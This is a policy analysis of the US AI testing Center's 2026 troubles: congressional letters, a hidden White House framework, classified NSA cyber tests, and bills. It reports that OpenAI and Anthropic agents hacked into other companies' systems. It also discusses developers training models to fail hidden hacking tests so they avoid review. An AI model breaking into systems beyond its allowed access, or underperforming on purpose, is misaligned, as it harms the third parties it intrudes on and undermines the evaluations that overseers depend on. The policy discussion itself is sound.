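### Three letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, was the first to object in writing. On June 26 he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the Center continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and that the Center's reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the Center.

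Only Budd signed this letter, though some accounts describe it as bipartisan. The confusion probably comes from an early version of his press release, the Office of Senator Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). An archived copy credited a "coalition of bipartisan Senators", and his office later edited the text.

On August 3, five Senate Democrats (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials. They were more concerned with the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI than with the Center's reports. They asked what standards the administration uses, which laws it relies on, how a company can appeal, what role each agency has, and whether outside experts can take part in the classified tests.

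The senators' main argument was that customers who can lose an American model overnight, without explanation, may buy a Chinese one instead. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Schiff, the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension. This is weak evidence at best, since other news could have moved the price. The senators' general point doesn't depend on it, because a company that builds its products on a model needs to know that the model will remain available.

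Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary on August 13 to ask why officials had removed the page about the May agreements and blocked the Center's reports. In the letter, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published, he was mostly concerned about the missing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. He cited the Center's July study of Kimi K3, so he knew that the Center had not stopped publishing altogether.

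### The unpublished framework

In early August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework and would discuss it with companies, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

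The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On September 1 it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices to get an answer. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is now choosing which companies can release products and who gets to use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

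The two sides reached an agreement later that month. In a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Twenty-eight groups had written to the President on September 9. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favor small government, to the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They pointed out that large companies would know the rules while small and open-source developers would not.

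The groups were right to separate the rules from the tests. Publishing the classified hacking tasks could help an attacker or let a developer prepare for them, but an attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can contest it.

### The company accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump asked the leading developers for what he called "tremendous self-policing". They agreed to try to keep their AI tools from breaking into systems in unintended ways, and to work with "independent auditors" who would check that the tools work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the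 companies comply.

The accord gives private auditors a job that the Center might have done. In the ABC News story, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role was left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. One answer is that the Center is publicly funded, while a company chooses its own auditor. However, a company can also refuse to be tested by the Center. The auditors may still see more than the Center, because companies can give them internal records that the Center has no known right to read.

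On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff. None of the four leaders comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

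Eight days later, news came that three of the Center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA, which cited The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the Center. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the Center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

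According to a November 8 Associated Press story, the Center informally reports to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials and doesn't identify the office, so it may describe the October plan or something wider. Officially, the Center is still part of NIST. If the White House directs the Center informally, there may be no written record of who decided to delay a report or drop a test, and Congress would struggle to hold anyone responsible.

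### The case for secrecy and a closer White House

As with the Center's own tests, publishing a working jailbreak could help attackers, and companies may share more if the government keeps their secrets. The executive order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules.

Secrecy also makes the tests harder to game. Developers usually want their models to score well, and hidden questions stop them from training on the answers. Under the order, they may instead want a low score, because a model that scores below the threshold avoids the 30-day review. A developer that wanted a low score and knew the tasks could train its model to fail them.

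Staff at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the order soon after Trump signed it. They saw it as a recognition that frontier models are a national security challenge, and as a start on the institutions the government will need as models improve.

The main argument for bringing the Center closer to the White House is that it would have more influence. In June the Center had test results on one of Anthropic's models but apparently little say in what happened to the model. Staff who work for Kratsios and Cairncross would at least be near the people making such decisions. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the move could bring more money, though there isn't much evidence for that yet. The administration asked Congress to give the Center $27 million for 2027 well before it planned to move anyone.

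OpenAI wants a stronger Center, though not necessarily one under the White House. In June it called for giving the Center more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed with officials how to preserve the Center's power. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the Center could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI has an obvious interest here because it has worked with the Center since 2024, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might worry about security officials delaying their releases.

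Others in Trump's circle were more worried about testing itself. According to the Hindustan Times story, David Sacks and other White House advisers had warned that an overzealous process could slow down new models, whoever ran it.

### The case against

Nobody outside government can check an unpublished result. The Center published its benchmarks and explained its method, so critics could dispute its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind American models. The Center also found a difference in its test settings only because other testers had posted their transcripts. Classified tests will also contain mistakes, but far fewer people will be able to find them.

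The Federation of American Scientists objects in particular to giving one official, the NSA director, the power to set the standard and decide which models meet it. The people best placed to notice a badly chosen threshold will be the ones who chose it. The director has to consult other officials but does not need their agreement.

A simple example shows why the choice needs checking. Suppose that the threshold were a score of 50% on 100 hacking tasks, and that a certain model could solve 45% of all such tasks. The standard error of its score would be

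√(0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. Because of chance alone, the model would reach the threshold about 18% of the time. A model that could solve 55% would miss it about 13% of the time. An outside statistician would probably ask for more tasks, or for a second round of tests whenever a score fell near the line. The real tests may already have such rules, but the public has no way of knowing.

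The NSA may also want to use the models whose dangers it is judging. It gathers foreign intelligence, partly by getting into other countries' computers, and a model that is good at finding unknown security flaws could help it do that. This work also gives the agency expertise that NIST lacks.

Critics worry about two kinds of political interference. Some told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the Center's findings to please the industry. Protect Democracy fears that officials will favor some companies over others, because the administration has already retaliated against developers that refused certain uses of their technology. Neither complaint shows that anyone has changed a test result, but both would be easier to dismiss if the results were public.

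Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, which works on civil liberties, objected more broadly. He argued in the ABC News story that by putting Clayton and Michael in charge, the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this pushes aside AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He also thinks that letting companies police themselves weakens independent checks, and that the government should explain its decisions publicly. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run institutions this powerful.

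The case for secrecy is strong for test questions, attack methods and models that are not yet on sale. It is much weaker for a short summary published a few weeks after a model's release, when customers and criminals can already try the model. The Center published such summaries in 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the Center has to leave something out, it could say so, as METR did in its report on Anthropic.

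### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October that federally funded research centers assess the government's cyber tests and that the agencies keep the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies use them. The research centers' agreements with the government restrict their other work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in which models qualify.

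They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department pays for several of the centers that the federation named, and the NSA is part of that department. An assessor could still catch technical errors, which is the federation's main aim, but it might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the whole approach was wrong. Sending the assessor's findings to Congress as well, with a classified annex if necessary, would reduce this problem.

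NIST would need to grow little under this plan, because the assessors would do the testing and the Defense Department would presumably pay them. The federation does want NIST to write public criteria for "trusted partners", in consultation with the NSA and CISA, since the order has none. NIST already does this kind of work, and a few people could probably draft the criteria within months.

### A basis in law

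The executive branch created the Center, renamed it twice and could abolish it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June, would establish it in law. The bill limits funding to $20 million a year because, according to Transformer, that was the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling on what an introduced bill could authorize for the Center. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought that under the bill the Center could do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

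The bill would also order a study of whether to move the Center out of NIST and give it more authority. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security experts, but the move would put the Center further from NIST's measurement specialists.

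Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The discussion draft is dated June 2, the day Trump signed his order. It would authorize $100 million for the Center and move it out of NIST to become a separate part of the Commerce Department. The Center would license and oversee private organizations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. According to Transformer, a provision that would override state AI laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

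Legal status would make the Center harder to abolish, but the White House could still control what it publishes unless Congress also wrote a duty to publish into the law. Congress could, for example, require an unclassified summary within 60 days of a model's release, or a written explanation to Congress if the Center withheld one. Such a rule would cost very little because the Center already writes up its tests. Licensing auditors, however, would require many more people than the Center's present 30 or so, because it would have to examine applicants, inspect their work and deal with complaints.

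### Mandatory testing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

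Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The worry is that large companies will support rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Anthropic could pay for outside testing more easily than a start-up could. Congress could limit this effect by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train.

Compulsory testing would remove the oldest weakness in the Center's work, which is that a developer can refuse. How much NIST would have to grow depends on who does the testing. If private evaluators did it, the government would still need people who could judge their competence and question their findings. If the Center did it, the work could easily exceed its staff. Suppose that five companies each release four major models a year, and that each model needs as much work as OpenAI's three testing campaigns on its biological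 safeguards, or about two and a half years of one person's time:

20 models × 2.5 = 50 full-time people

These testers would cost about $23 million a year at the Institute for Progress's full rate, and they would test only biological safeguards. They could reuse some of their tools, and many models would need less attention, so the real number might be much lower. But even half as many testers would take up most of the Center's current staff.

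An agency with the power to block a training run would need testers, but also people to make the decision, hear the company's objections and defend the result in court. NIST has never had that kind of power, which is partly why companies have been willing to show the Center their unreleased models. If Congress wants a regulator, it could give the power to another agency and leave the measurements to the Center. The Center would still have to grow, but the official who decided whether to stop a company would not have designed the test.
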